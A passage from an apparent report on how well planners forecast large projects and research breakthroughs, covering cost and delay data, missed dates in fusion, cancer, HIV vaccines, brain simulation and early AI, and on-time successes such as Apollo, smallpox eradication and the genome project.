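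A separate study of energy projects, summarized by Balkan Green Energy News, found that more than three fifths went over budget. Hydrogen production and carbon capture projects, which use two of the newer technologies, ran significantly late and over budget.

### Fat tails

An average overrun can be a poor guide to what usually happens. Suppose ten projects each have a budget of $10 million. Two cost $9 million, four cost $10 million, two cost $11 million, one costs $15 million and one costs $85 million. The median cost equals the budget, but the average is $18 million, an overrun of 80 percent, almost all of it from the $85 million project.

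Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, found that the median project among 4,677 IT projects cost 1.0 times its estimate, while the mean was 1.8 times. The worst overrun was on a small job that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. According to figures from Flyvbjerg and Gardner's book, quoted in strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, about 18 percent of IT projects overran by more than 50 percent, and those overran by 447 percent on average. They add about 80 percentage points (0.18 × 447) to the average overrun, which accounts for all of it, so the other 82 percent of projects came in roughly on budget as a group.

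A distribution like this has a fat tail, meaning extreme values are far more common than a bell curve would predict. For projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the 2022 study fitted a curve in which the share of projects costing more than *x* times the estimate falls in proportion to *x*^−1.3. On this curve, about 41 percent (2^−1.3) of the projects that cost more than twice their estimate cost more than four times the estimate, and about 16 percent cost more than eight times. Costs above ten times the estimate were more common than the curve predicts.

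The 2022 study suggests that such tails arise because the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a fault in one disrupts others. A computer simulation of this process produced similar overruns, which makes the explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it. Whatever the cause, the typical IT project shows little sign of this risk, and adding 80 percent to every budget would give most projects too much money and the worst ones far too little.

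### Which projects, and which estimate?

Flyvbjerg's projects are not a random sample. For the IT study, his team asked 367 firms for data and only 29 agreed. Firms that keep careful records and will share them are probably better run than most. The data also leave out canceled projects. Both problems suggest that projects overall do worse than these data show. About half of the IT projects provide a partial check, because they came from US government agencies that had to release their records under freedom of information law. Their tail of extreme overruns was not significantly different from that of the other projects.

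Another kind of selection makes the figures weaker evidence of overconfidence. Suppose that estimators are honest and err equally often in both directions. Officials will tend to approve projects that look cheap, which include more of those whose costs were underestimated. The approved projects will then overrun on average even though no estimator was biased. But their estimates would be no more reliable than if bias had caused the overruns.

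Critics also dispute what an overrun means. Peter Love, a construction researcher, attributes overruns more to changes in a project's scope as it develops than to planners' psychology or dishonesty, according to *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018). If a city orders a four-lane bridge and later asks for six lanes, the higher cost is little evidence that the engineers were overconfident. Flyvbjerg accepts that scope changes raise costs, but replies that planners keep underestimating how much the scope will change.

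Flyvbjerg's reply seems right for judging how reliable estimates are, as it did with the Scandinavian sea crossings. Marshall and Meckling had already noticed that estimators excused their errors by saying they had priced a different design, but the Air Force wanted to know the cost of a missile that worked. Love's objection still matters for interpreting the size of an overrun, because some of the extra money may have paid for things that weren't in the original plan.

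The size of an overrun also depends on the baseline. Flyvbjerg and colleagues measure from the estimate at the final decision to invest, and note that starting from an early feasibility study would make the overruns significantly larger. Starting at construction would usually make them smaller, as it did for the Dutch projects that Cantarelli and colleagues studied. Other researchers have also found smaller overruns for some kinds of work. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013) cites a study by Odeck in which the average overrun was 7.9 percent, about half of Flyvbjerg's figure for roads. Both figures are much smaller than the overruns on nuclear plants or ambitious missiles.

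### NASA and the Webb telescope

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviews NASA's largest projects every year. According to GAO's *NASA* (2026), the 18 projects then in development had together accumulated 14 years of delay and $4.7 billion in cost overruns. The Orion crew capsule accounted for almost three quarters of the overruns. Only two of the projects were delayed during the previous year, by one month each.

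One of those two was the Low Boom Flight Demonstrator, an experimental supersonic aircraft. It first flew in October 2025, one month later than NASA had expected the year before, but a year behind its revised baseline and more than three and a half years behind its original one. When managers keep revising the date, comparing a project only with the previous year's forecast can understate its total delay.

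The totals are also a poor measure of whether NASA is improving. Next year's total will fall by about $3.5 billion because Orion flew in April 2026 and is no longer in development. The new projects that replace it will start with no overruns.

NASA's longer record is better than its reputation. GAO's *NASA* (2025) found that 30 of 53 major projects since 2009 had kept growth in development cost below 15 percent. Three projects connected with Artemis, the program to return astronauts to the Moon, caused almost half of the overruns. Some missions beat their plans, including the Interstellar Mapping and Acceleration Probe, which launched three months early and under budget in 2025. But NASA sets a project's baseline cost and schedule only after a team has developed the technology and finished a preliminary design. Most research programs announce their dates at an earlier stage.

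The James Webb Space Telescope shows how far a project can overrun its early estimates when much of the technology is new. The National Academy of Sciences estimated a cost of $1 billion when it endorsed the telescope in 2001. Fox News reports that an early target for launch was 2007. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The James Webb Space Telescope* (2018), NASA formally committed in 2009 to a cost of about $5 billion and a launch in June 2014. An independent review found the next year that neither was achievable, and in 2011 a House committee recommended canceling the telescope. NASA drew up a new plan, and Congress let the work continue but capped development costs at $8 billion.

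The new plan appeared to work for several years, and in December 2016 GAO found that the project was meeting its cost commitments. Then workers discovered problems while assembling and testing the spacecraft. They had applied the wrong voltage during one electrical test, and sunshield fasteners that had been installed badly months earlier came loose during a vibration test. In March 2018 NASA told Congress that the project would probably exceed the cost cap. A second independent review blamed human error, hidden defects, inexperience with new technologies, the system's complexity and "excessive optimism".

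GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2021) explains why so many problems appeared late. The cooling system and the roughly tennis-court-sized sunshield were the first of their kind. The assembled telescope was also too large to unfold in a chamber that simulated space, so engineers tested the parts separately and relied on analysis for the rest.

Webb launched in December 2021, 90 months after the launch date set in the 2009 baseline. The delay factors below compare the time until launch that NASA expected at each date with the actual time from that date.

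| Forecast made | Forecast launch | Estimated total cost | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | June 2014 | $5.0 billion | about 2.4 |
| September 2011 | October 2018 | $8.8 billion | about 1.4 |
| June 2018 | March 2021 | $9.7 billion | about 1.3 |
| July 2020 | October 2021 | $9.7 billion | about 1.1 |

The forecasts became more accurate as less work remained, but every one gave too early a date, including those NASA made after outside reviewers had criticized its optimism. The telescope has worked very well. NASA kept the performance it wanted and accepted delays and higher costs, as happened with the 1950s weapons.

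### Typical delays

Researchers have collected less data on delays than on costs, but the figures are fairly consistent.

| Projects | Number | Typical delay factor | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| US weapons, 1950s | 10 | 1.5 (mean) | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Software at one company | 106 | 2.0 (mean) | Not available |
| Pressurized-water nuclear reactors | 121 | 1.4 (median), 1.6 (mean) | 95% late |
| Projects similar to nuclear waste storage | 200 | 1.4 (median) | One in five above 2.0 |

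The software figure comes from a study by Little that Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite in their work on IT. The reactor figures come from the National Infrastructure Commission's *Technical annex OGP nuclear power reference classes*. The last row comes from *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019), which used past projects to predict how late a storage site might be.

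Large technical projects that finish therefore typically take about 1.4 to 2 times as long as their planners forecast, and a substantial minority take longer still. Kahneman's curriculum team was unusually late, taking four times as long as it forecast. For a research program, the range is more likely to be too low than too high, because it leaves out projects that never finished and because most of these planners knew roughly what they were going to build when they made their forecasts.

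## Which programs promised a breakthrough by a date and missed it?

The best-known missed dates come from fusion power, cancer research, AIDS vaccines, brain simulation and early artificial intelligence. In each case, nobody knew how to reach the goal when the date was set. People remember these programs partly because they missed their dates, so these cases can't show how often such programs fail. They do show how late each goal was reached, if at all, and that the leaders' original statements were often more careful than the versions people now repeat.

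### Fusion power

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as happens in the Sun. A power plant would have to keep its fuel at around 100 million degrees long enough to get more energy out than it puts in. Most programs try to hold the hot fuel, a plasma, in place with magnets, usually in a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak. Others fire lasers at a tiny pellet of fuel.

In February 1968 *Science News* reported a forecast by David Rose, a fusion researcher at MIT, which Temming reprints in *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*. Rose thought full-scale development could begin within five years, and that it "might take 20 to 30 years beyond that" for fusion to reach the power grid. Counting the full five years, that meant fusion power between 1993 and 2003. The headline, "Power within 30 years", omitted the "might" and up to five years of the forecast.

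US government planners made their dates for fusion depend on funding. *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), published by ERDA, the Department of Energy's predecessor, laid out five paths to a demonstration reactor, the last step before commercial plants.

| Path | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978 on, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| I. Steady research at an arbitrary level | "might never be built" | Not given |
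| II. Moderate growth | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive (the reference case) | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effective effort | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Path II would have cost more than the two faster paths after it because the laboratories would have had to run longer. The planners warned that faster paths could be riskier and that others would decide the funding.

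In the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980*, Congress set a national goal of operating a demonstration plant "at the turn of the twenty-first century". It also told the Energy Department to have an engineering device running by 1990 that achieved at least a burning plasma, in which fusion reactions provide most of the heating. The department had opposed an earlier version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980). Nobody built either machine. A government advisory committee, FPAC (1990), then proposed a demonstration plant by 2025 and a commercial one by 2040, and the 2025 date has passed too.

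The managers of the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, aimed for ignition, meaning that a fuel pellet releases more energy than the lasers deliver to it. Fumento (2017), in *State of the Union*, recounts that they first set a date of 2010 and then moved it to 2012. They missed both, and by 2016 the Energy Department was questioning whether the facility could reach ignition in its existing form. The facility achieved ignition in December 2022, when a pellet released 3.15 megajoules after the lasers had delivered 2.05. That was about 13.7 years after the facility's completion in 2009, compared with the 3.5 years its managers had allowed.

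The critics had been overconfident as well. Stephen Bodner, a physicist who had worked on fusion at the same laboratory, predicted in 1995 that ignition would not occur. His prediction was more accurate than the managers' forecast for a decade after the facility opened, but the facility eventually achieved ignition. The result was still far from a power plant, since the lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid to deliver two megajoules.

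ITER, a very large tokamak that 35 nations are building in France, has yet to operate. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that construction began in 2010 with first plasma planned for 2018, and that the project's council later moved the date to 2025. Under a plan announced in 2024, research operations will start in 2034, 24 years after construction began, compared with the eight years originally planned for first plasma. World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline* notes that the project says the old and new plans are not directly comparable, because the machine that starts up in 2034 will be much more complete. ITER (2024) describes the old first plasma as a brief, low-energy test with little scientific value.

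A better comparison is the date when ITER starts running on deuterium and tritium, the fuel mixture for its full-power experiments. The 2016 schedule had this in 2035 and the new one has it in 2039, so the wait, counted from 2016, has grown from 19 years to 23. The delay looks mild partly because the 2016 schedule was itself a revision. ITER's director general conceded that the planning had been "too optimistic", according to Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*. By July 2026, assembly was almost six months ahead of the latest schedule.

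Private companies have set much earlier dates. In 2014 Lockheed Martin forecast a test reactor within a year, a prototype within five years and an operational device within another five. It had produced none of them by 2024. Helion, an American company, expected its Polaris prototype to demonstrate net electricity (more than the machine consumes) as early as 2024. Neuhauser (2026) reports in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that the company now describes the goal as "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which requires only converting some fusion energy into electricity. Helion says the old term caused confusion, but the new test is far easier to pass, so this is goal substitution whatever the motive.

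Helion has also removed from its website a prediction that its first power plant would produce electricity by 2028. It now says the plant will "begin initial operations" that year but does not define the phrase. An executive has ruled out full power in 2028. The company may still meet the deadline in its contract with Microsoft, which requires the plant to be on the grid and operating by the end of 2028.

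Commonwealth Fusion Systems once planned to have its SPARC tokamak running in 2025. In August 2026 it was still finishing assembly, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026), and it expects its first power plant to supply the grid in the early 2030s. On the company's blog, Shankland writes in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (2026) that only one machine has achieved net fusion energy so far.

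According to an old joke, fusion is always 30 years away. Turchi (2022), a physicist with 60 years in the field, offers a variant in his letter *Fusion power's future*. In his version, the promised wait always equals the time already spent, so after ten years of work researchers expected a reactor within another ten, and after thirty years, within another thirty. He adds that people used to tell the same joke about electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use.

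In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tried to test the joke that fusion is always decades away, using 45 publications from 1986 to 2022. They concluded that scientists 30 years earlier had expected the first fusion electricity in 19.3 years. That estimate was 28.3 years a decade later, 27.8 years a decade after that, and 17.8 years at the time of the paper. They took this as proof that the joke was wrong and that progress was accelerating.

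The data can't support that conclusion, because about a dozen of the 46 entries in the review's table are versions of the joke. One comes from a book that tries to dispel the notion that fusion is "always 50 years away", and the review counts this as a forecast of 50 years. The straight-line trends toward shorter waits were not statistically significant. Curved trends fitted better, but they were fitted to the same mixture of forecasts and jokes. Even if every entry were a real forecast, falling estimates would show only that scientists had become more hopeful, as they also were in the 1970s.

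Some of the entries are real forecasts, and a few of those are cautious. A 1989 committee predicted that large-scale commercial fusion would arrive no earlier than 2015 and probably after 2030, which could still turn out to be right. A 2016 article described commercial fusion electricity as "probably still 10 years away", and ten years have now passed.

### Did fusion fail for lack of money?

Fusion researchers often explain their missed dates by saying they never got the money those dates depended on. Paz-Soldan argues in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that governments funded the field at a "sub-critical level" for much of its history. Budgets surged after the 1970s energy crisis and collapsed once oil became cheap again.

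The figures support him. US spending on magnetic fusion peaked in 1984 at about $470 million, or roughly $300 million in 1978 dollars. Path III called for about $650 million that year, and even Path II called for $413 million. By the late 1990s the budget was below $250 million before adjusting for inflation. The 1980 act called for funding to double within seven years, but Congress left the sums to later laws and never provided the money.

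The 1998 date was a conditional forecast, and because its condition was never met, nobody can say whether it was overconfident. The planners also said that a practical system might never be built if funding stayed at an arbitrary level. Of their five forecasts, this one is closest to what happened.

However, the funded parts of the program were also late. The planners expected the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor, which the government was already funding, to start in mid-1981. It started in December 1982 and first ran on deuterium and tritium in 1993. It never reached breakeven, the point at which fusion power equals the power used to heat the plasma. The National Ignition Facility cost about four times its original estimate and missed its date by ten years. Governments have kept funding ITER through similar overruns.

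The researchers also met technical problems they had not foreseen. The 1980 act stated that a lack of money, rather than "technical barriers", was limiting progress. Within about two years, experiments showed that tokamaks held heat less well as operators increased the heating power, which made a reactor look harder to build. More money would probably have brought fusion closer, but is unlikely to have produced a demonstration plant by 1998.

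The lack of money is a better excuse for the scientists than for anyone who relied on their date, who should have considered how likely the funding was. If an electricity company in 1976 gave Path III a 20 percent chance of being fully funded, and a 50 percent chance of working on time if it was, the company should have put the chance of a reactor in 1998 at about 10 percent.

### Cancer

In December 1969 a group of campaigners bought a full-page newspaper advertisement with the headline "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer." They quoted Sidney Farber, a pioneer of chemotherapy, who said "We are so close to a cure for cancer", and asked why the country shouldn't try to conquer the disease by its 200th birthday, in 1976. President Nixon took up the cause and in December 1971 signed the National Cancer Act, which gave the National Cancer Institute more money and independence. The 1976 date was the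 campaigners' aspiration, and the act set no date for a cure.

This time the institute got the money, and its annual budget rose from $233 million in 1971 to about $760 million in 1976. In the mid-1980s the institute set a goal of halving the cancer death rate by 2000. In 2003 its director, Andrew von Eschenbach, announced the goal of eliminating "suffering and death due to cancer" by 2015. He explained that he thought doctors could prevent some cancers and turn the rest into diseases people live with, but that he did not expect cancer itself to disappear.

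The table compares these goals with official US death rates, adjusted for the aging of the population.

| Year | Cancer deaths per 100,000 people | Goal for that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 199 | |
| 1980 | 208 | |
| 1990 | 216 | |
| 2000 | 200 | About half the mid-1980s rate, or roughly 105 |
| 2003 | 190 | |
| 2015 | 159 | No deaths |
| 2022 | 142 | |

The US cancer death rate was almost exactly the same in 2000 as in 1970. Between 2003 and 2015 the rate fell by about a sixth, but the number of deaths rose from about 557,000 to about 596,000 because the population grew and aged. The institute stopped promoting the 2015 goal long before 2015. Even the more modest goal of halving the 1980s rate had still not been met in 2022.

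The program still had substantial successes. The American Cancer Society calculates that the cancer death rate fell by 34 percent between its peak in 1991 and 2022. Much of the decline came from people giving up smoking, and some from earlier detection and better treatment. Doctors can now cure most children who have the most common childhood leukemia. But "cancer" covers hundreds of diseases with different causes, so one discovery could hardly conquer them all, although the comparison with the Moon landing implied that it could.

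### An AIDS vaccine

On April 23, 1984, Margaret Heckler, the US Secretary of Health and Human Services, announced that government scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS, a virus now called HIV. She said she hoped to have a vaccine "ready for testing" in about two years, though she is often said to have promised the vaccine itself by then. The first American trial of a candidate vaccine in people began in 1987, a little over three years after her announcement. She also said a blood test would be widely available within about six months, and regulators licensed one after ten. Each took about 1.7 times as long as she had estimated.

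Those forecasts were good by the standards of this section. The mistake was to assume that a vaccine ready for testing was close to being a working vaccine. For most diseases that have vaccines, many people recover naturally and are then immune, so researchers know what kind of immune response to imitate. But almost nobody clears HIV naturally. The virus also mutates very quickly and inserts its genes into the patient's cells, where the immune system can't easily find them.

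President Clinton set the next date in a May 1997 speech, when he called on the country to develop an AIDS vaccine "within the next decade". He compared the effort to President Kennedy's commitment to reach the Moon. The date was a target, and Clinton said there were no guarantees. But he also forecast eventual success, saying it was "no longer a question of whether we can develop an AIDS vaccine", only of when.

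In September 2007, four months after the deadline, the drug company Merck stopped a large trial of its HIV vaccine because the vaccine wasn't working. Results reported in 2009 from a trial in Thailand showed that another vaccine had cut infections by 31 percent, too little for general use, and a modified version later failed in South Africa. Further large trials failed in 2021 and 2023. No HIV vaccine has reached the market, more than 29 years after Clinton's speech.

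Worldwide spending on HIV vaccine research roughly tripled between 2000 and 2007, so lack of money is a poor explanation for the missed date. Other researchers achieved much of the benefit with drugs. Combination therapies introduced in the mid-1990s made HIV a manageable disease for people who can get them, and in 2025 American regulators approved lenacapavir, a preventive drug injected only twice a year. A forecast of "a highly effective way to prevent HIV infection" would have been much more accurate than a forecast of a vaccine.

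### A simulated brain

In July 2009, Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, told an audience in Oxford that it was not impossible to build a human brain and that "we can do it within 10 years". He was then leading the Blue Brain Project, which was building a detailed computer model of a small piece of rat brain.

In 2013 the European Union chose Henry Markram's proposal for the Human Brain Project as one of two flagship research programs, planned to run for ten years with a budget of more than €1 billion. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter objecting to the project's management and narrow aims. After independent mediation, the project changed its leadership and shifted its focus from simulating a whole brain to building databases, maps and computing tools for other researchers.

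The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 after spending about €600 million. Its researchers had published thousands of papers, made a detailed three-dimensional atlas of the human brain and set up EBRAINS, a shared digital platform, but they had not simulated a human brain. Henry Markram's own team had published its best-known simulation in 2015, covering about 31,000 neurons from a rat. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, nearly three million times as many.

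The project did not come close to Markram's goal. Nobody knew how the neurons in a human brain were connected, or how much detail a model needed, so even with unlimited computing power the team would not have known what to simulate. The project also received less money than planned, and after the mediation it was no longer really trying to meet the goal, but it was too far from succeeding for either to matter.

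With a vague enough definition of success, this missed forecast would count as met. In 2005, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich had already run a model of 100 billion very simple artificial neurons, more than a human brain contains. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days, and nobody thought the model could think. Markram's talking hologram was a joke, but it was a much better test of success than the number of neurons.

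### Early artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence got its name from a funding proposal that John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon made to the Rockefeller Foundation in August 1955. They asked for money to hold a two-month workshop of ten people at Dartmouth College the following summer. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. They wrote that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems", though later writers sometimes claim that they expected to solve all of them in one summer.

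That forecast was optimistic but modest, and it is hard to judge whether it was met. The most impressive result shown in 1956 was the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had done most of the work on it before the workshop began.

In a November 1957 speech, which he and Newell published the next year, Simon made four predictions for the following ten years. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer would write music that critics valued. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them.

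None of Simon's four predictions had clearly come true by 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, almost 30 years late. In October 1996, a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. Some mathematicians would not call that theorem important and would say the prediction came true later. Whether the music prediction came true depends on which critics one asks, and the psychology prediction never came true as Simon stated it.

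Other leaders made the same error about chess and bet money on it. In 1968 McCarthy and a British colleague, Donald Michie, bet the Scottish chess master David Levy that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy won the bet in 1978. Simon also wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, and Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Both predictions were plainly wrong by the mid-1980s.

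Alan Turing, who was not running a program or asking for money, did better. In 1950 he predicted that in about 50 years a computer with about a billion bits of memory would imitate a human in typed conversation so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying it after five minutes. Ordinary computers had that much memory by 2000, but none could hold such a conversation. In 2024, about 24 years later than he predicted, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that people took the language model GPT-4 for a human 54 percent of the time after five minutes, which met Turing's standard.

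Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982, with a ten-year plan to build computers that would reason from stored knowledge and communicate in ordinary language. Early plans included a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90 percent accuracy. The ministry spent about $400 million, so the project did not fail for lack of money.

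Engineers on Japan's Fifth Generation project built working parallel computers that ran logical inferences at roughly the low end of the planned speed, but the project did not achieve the abilities that speed was meant to provide. The machines needed special software and few companies wanted to buy them, while ordinary computers were improving quickly. The project had also dropped or handed off many of its language goals by the time it wound down in 1992, when the ministry offered the software free to anyone. Good machine translation became common more than 20 years later, and it came from neural networks, which learn from examples, rather than from the explicit logical rules the project had relied on.

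### How late were they?

The table leaves out the Dartmouth workshop and the Fifth Generation project because neither had a single clear test of success. For goals that nobody has reached, the delay factor is a minimum as of December 2026 and grows every year. The factor also depends heavily on how far away the original deadline was. The campaigners of 1969 score worse than Rose mainly because they allowed less than seven years, while he allowed up to 35.

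The five goals that people eventually reached took between 1.5 and 4 times as long as forecast, with three taking about four times as long. Large engineering projects typically take 1.4 to 2 times as long as forecast, so these programs did worse, though the cases are few and most are famous because they missed their dates. Only the statements by Rose, Markram, Simon and Turing were straightforward forecasts, and all four gave dates that were too early.

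| Goal and year announced | Kind of statement | Time allowed | Actual time or status | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion power on the grid (Rose, 1968) | Forecast | 25–35 years | Not reached after 58 years | Over 1.6 |
| Fusion demonstration reactor (1976 plan, Path III) | Conditional forecast | 22 years | Not reached after 50 years; funding never came | Over 2.2 |
| Fusion engineering device (1980 act) | Target | 10 years | Not reached after 46 years | Over 4 |
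| Fusion demonstration plant (1980 act) | Target | 20 years | Not reached after 46 years | Over 2.2 |
| Laser ignition (from the facility's completion in 2009) | Target | 3.5 years | 13.7 years | 3.9 |
| ITER's first operation (from 2010) | Target | 8 years | 24 years on the current schedule, with a more complete machine | About 3 |
| Conquest of cancer (campaigners, 1969) | Aspiration | Under 7 years | Not reached after 57 years | Over 8 |
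| End of suffering and death from cancer (2003) | Aspiration | 12 years | Not reached after 23 years | Over 1.8 |
| AIDS vaccine ready for testing (Heckler, 1984) | Aspiration | 2 years | Over 3 years | About 1.7 |
| AIDS vaccine (Clinton, 1997) | Target | 10 years | Not reached after 29 years | Over 2.9 |
| Simulated human brain (Markram, 2009) | Forecast | 10 years | Not reached after 17 years | Over 1.7 |
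| Computer passing for human (Turing, 1950) | Forecast | 50 years | 74 years | 1.5 |
| Computer beating the world chess champion (Simon, 1957) | Forecast | 10 years | 39.5 years | About 4 |
| Computer proving an important new theorem (Simon, 1957) | Forecast | 10 years | 39 years, on a generous reading | 3.9 |

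## Which programs met their dates, and what did they have in common?

Some programs with goals as ambitious as fusion power finished roughly on time. The best known are the atomic bomb, the Apollo Moon landings, the eradication of smallpox, the Human Genome Project and the COVID-19 vaccines. Famous successes and failures can't be used to estimate a success rate, but the successes do show how accurate their original forecasts were. Comparing them with the failures may show why some programs finished on time and others didn't.

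### The atomic bomb

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that uranium atoms can split. Within months, several physicists realized that this might start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. In the summer of 1941 the MAUD Committee (1941), a group of British scientists, told their government that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943, assuming "no major difficulty of an entirely unforeseen character".

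American scientists were more cautious. In May 1941 the physicist Arthur Compton wrote in *Report of the Uranium Committee* that bombs "can hardly be anticipated before 1945". That November a committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941), which Compton also chaired, thought they might be available "within three or four years" if the country made every possible effort. The first test took place three years and eight months later, in July 1945.

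The British forecast had a delay factor of about 1.6, but some of the delay was political. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, recounts that the head of the American uranium committee filed the British report away without showing it to his scientists. The United States made a major commitment only in September 1942. The bomb took about 34 months from then, compared with the 30 the British had forecast.

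In June 1942, the leaders of the American atomic bomb program optimistically told President Roosevelt to expect a bomb by early 1944. Six months later, they had learned that each bomb would need several times more material than they had thought. In *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, Vannevar Bush (1942) gave an extremely small chance of producing one bomb per month before June 1944, a somewhat better chance before January 1945, and a good chance by the middle of 1945. The mid-1945 estimate was right to within weeks. Bush's forecast is one of the few in this history to give a range of dates with a rough probability for each.

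The cost forecasts were far too low. The British had estimated that a plant for separating uranium would cost £5 million, or $20 million, and Ord calculates that the American uranium plants cost more than 40 times as much. The National Academy's committee expected the whole effort to cost at most about $130 million, and Bush expected $400 million. By August 1945 the government had spent about $1.8 billion. With errors that large, a program on a fixed budget would have been delayed.

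Physicists understood the physics well but not completely. When Bush wrote his report, they had just achieved the first chain reaction, and they put the chance that uranium-235 would explode at 95 percent or better. But they could not test a bomb on a small scale, because less than a certain amount of material would not explode. Plutonium, the other possible explosive, unexpectedly needed a much more difficult design, in which conventional explosives crush a ball of the metal.

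The program could survive surprises like this because it pursued several approaches at once. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves (1945) explained that the planners had decided to build three huge plants, each using a different process, because they expected at least one process to fail, but none did. In April 1945 Groves expected the simpler uranium bomb to be ready around August 1. The Air Force dropped it on August 6 and the plutonium bomb three days later.

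### Apollo

In April 1961 President Kennedy asked whether the United States could beat the Soviet Union to any dramatic achievement in space. Existing plans put a Moon landing between 1970 and 1975. NASA's deputy administrator, Hugh Dryden, suggested 1967 as the earliest date for attempting one if the country accelerated its program (*Discussion Notes*). The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun thought a crash program could land in 1967 or 1968 (*Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States*, 1961), and Vice President Johnson gave Kennedy a date of 1966 or 1967 (*Evaluation of Space Program*, 1961).

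NASA's administrator, James Webb, did not want President Kennedy to promise a 1967 moon landing. He proposed "the end of the decade" instead, which gave the agency two more years to solve any problems, according to the history *The NASA Position*. Astronauts landed on July 20, 1969, five months before the public deadline but more than a year and a half after the NASA engineers' own target of 1967.

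NASA might easily have missed its public date for Apollo as well. NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* describes how George Mueller, the new head of human spaceflight, reviewed the program in 1963 and found that at its current pace the first landing might not happen until 1971. He cut the uncrewed test flights of the Saturn V rocket from six to three. In January 1967 a fire during a launch pad test killed three astronauts and set the program back by more than a year. NASA eventually flew only two of the uncrewed tests. Several engines malfunctioned on the second, and the agency put astronauts on the next flight. NASA kept both its goal and its date, but only by testing much less than it had planned.

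When Kennedy announced the goal of landing on the Moon, the United States had 15 minutes of experience with human spaceflight. But the Soviet Union had already put a person in orbit, and engineers understood how rockets worked. They still had to build one about ten times as powerful as the best Soviet rocket, along with a spacecraft that could land and return. Logsdon points out in *Planning for a Lunar Journey* that NASA could call a 1967 landing feasible because people had been planning one for years. Dryden wanted to develop solid-fuel and liquid-fuel rockets side by side in case one failed, but NASA ended up relying on one giant rocket and one lander design.

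NASA estimated Apollo's cost at about $20 billion and spent almost exactly that, according to *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*. But James Webb, NASA's administrator, had raised the estimates as far as he could to leave room for budget cuts. In October 1962, Webb told Kennedy that another $427 million that year would move the landing from late 1967 to mid-1967. According to NASA's later account, more money would not have sped up the lander, which wasn't ready until the summer of 1969 because its designers had basic technical problems to solve.

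### Smallpox

In 1959 the World Health Organization resolved to eradicate smallpox, but it gave the work little money. In January 1967 it began a more intensive campaign with a ten-year target. The last person to catch the disease naturally fell ill in Somalia in October 1977, so the campaign took ten years and almost ten months. Health workers searched for further cases for two years before the organization certified that smallpox had been eradicated.

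The smallpox campaign had the best starting point of the five programs. Doctors had used a vaccine since 1796, and Europe and North America had already eliminated the disease. The virus infected only humans and caused an obvious rash, so health workers could find almost every outbreak. Nobody knew whether they could do this in the poorest countries, some of them at war. The original strategy was to vaccinate at least 80 percent of the population. Teams later found that tracing each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it was often more effective.

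The whole smallpox campaign cost about $300 million, or 1.5 percent of what Apollo cost. Smallpox is still the only human disease anyone has eradicated. The World Health Organization, which ran the campaign, had begun a much more expensive one against malaria in 1955 and gave up on eradicating malaria worldwide in 1969.

### The human genome

The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read the three billion chemical letters of human DNA within 15 years, for about $3 billion. In April 2003, its leaders announced that they had finished, two and a half years early and slightly under budget.

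Scientists already knew how to read DNA when the Human Genome Project started, but their methods were too slow and expensive for a whole human genome. The planners bet that the cost would fall, and it did. Laboratories in six countries divided up the work. From 1998 they also had a commercial competitor, Celera, which used a faster method and pushed them to speed up.

The finished sequence covered only about 92 percent of the genome. The rest was too repetitive for existing machines to read, and the project's definition of "finished" allowed for such gaps. Another group filled nearly all of them in 2022. If the goal had been a complete sequence, the project would have taken about twice as long as planned. But the missing parts contained few known genes, and researchers could do most of what they had wanted with the 2003 version, so it seems fair to call the project a success.

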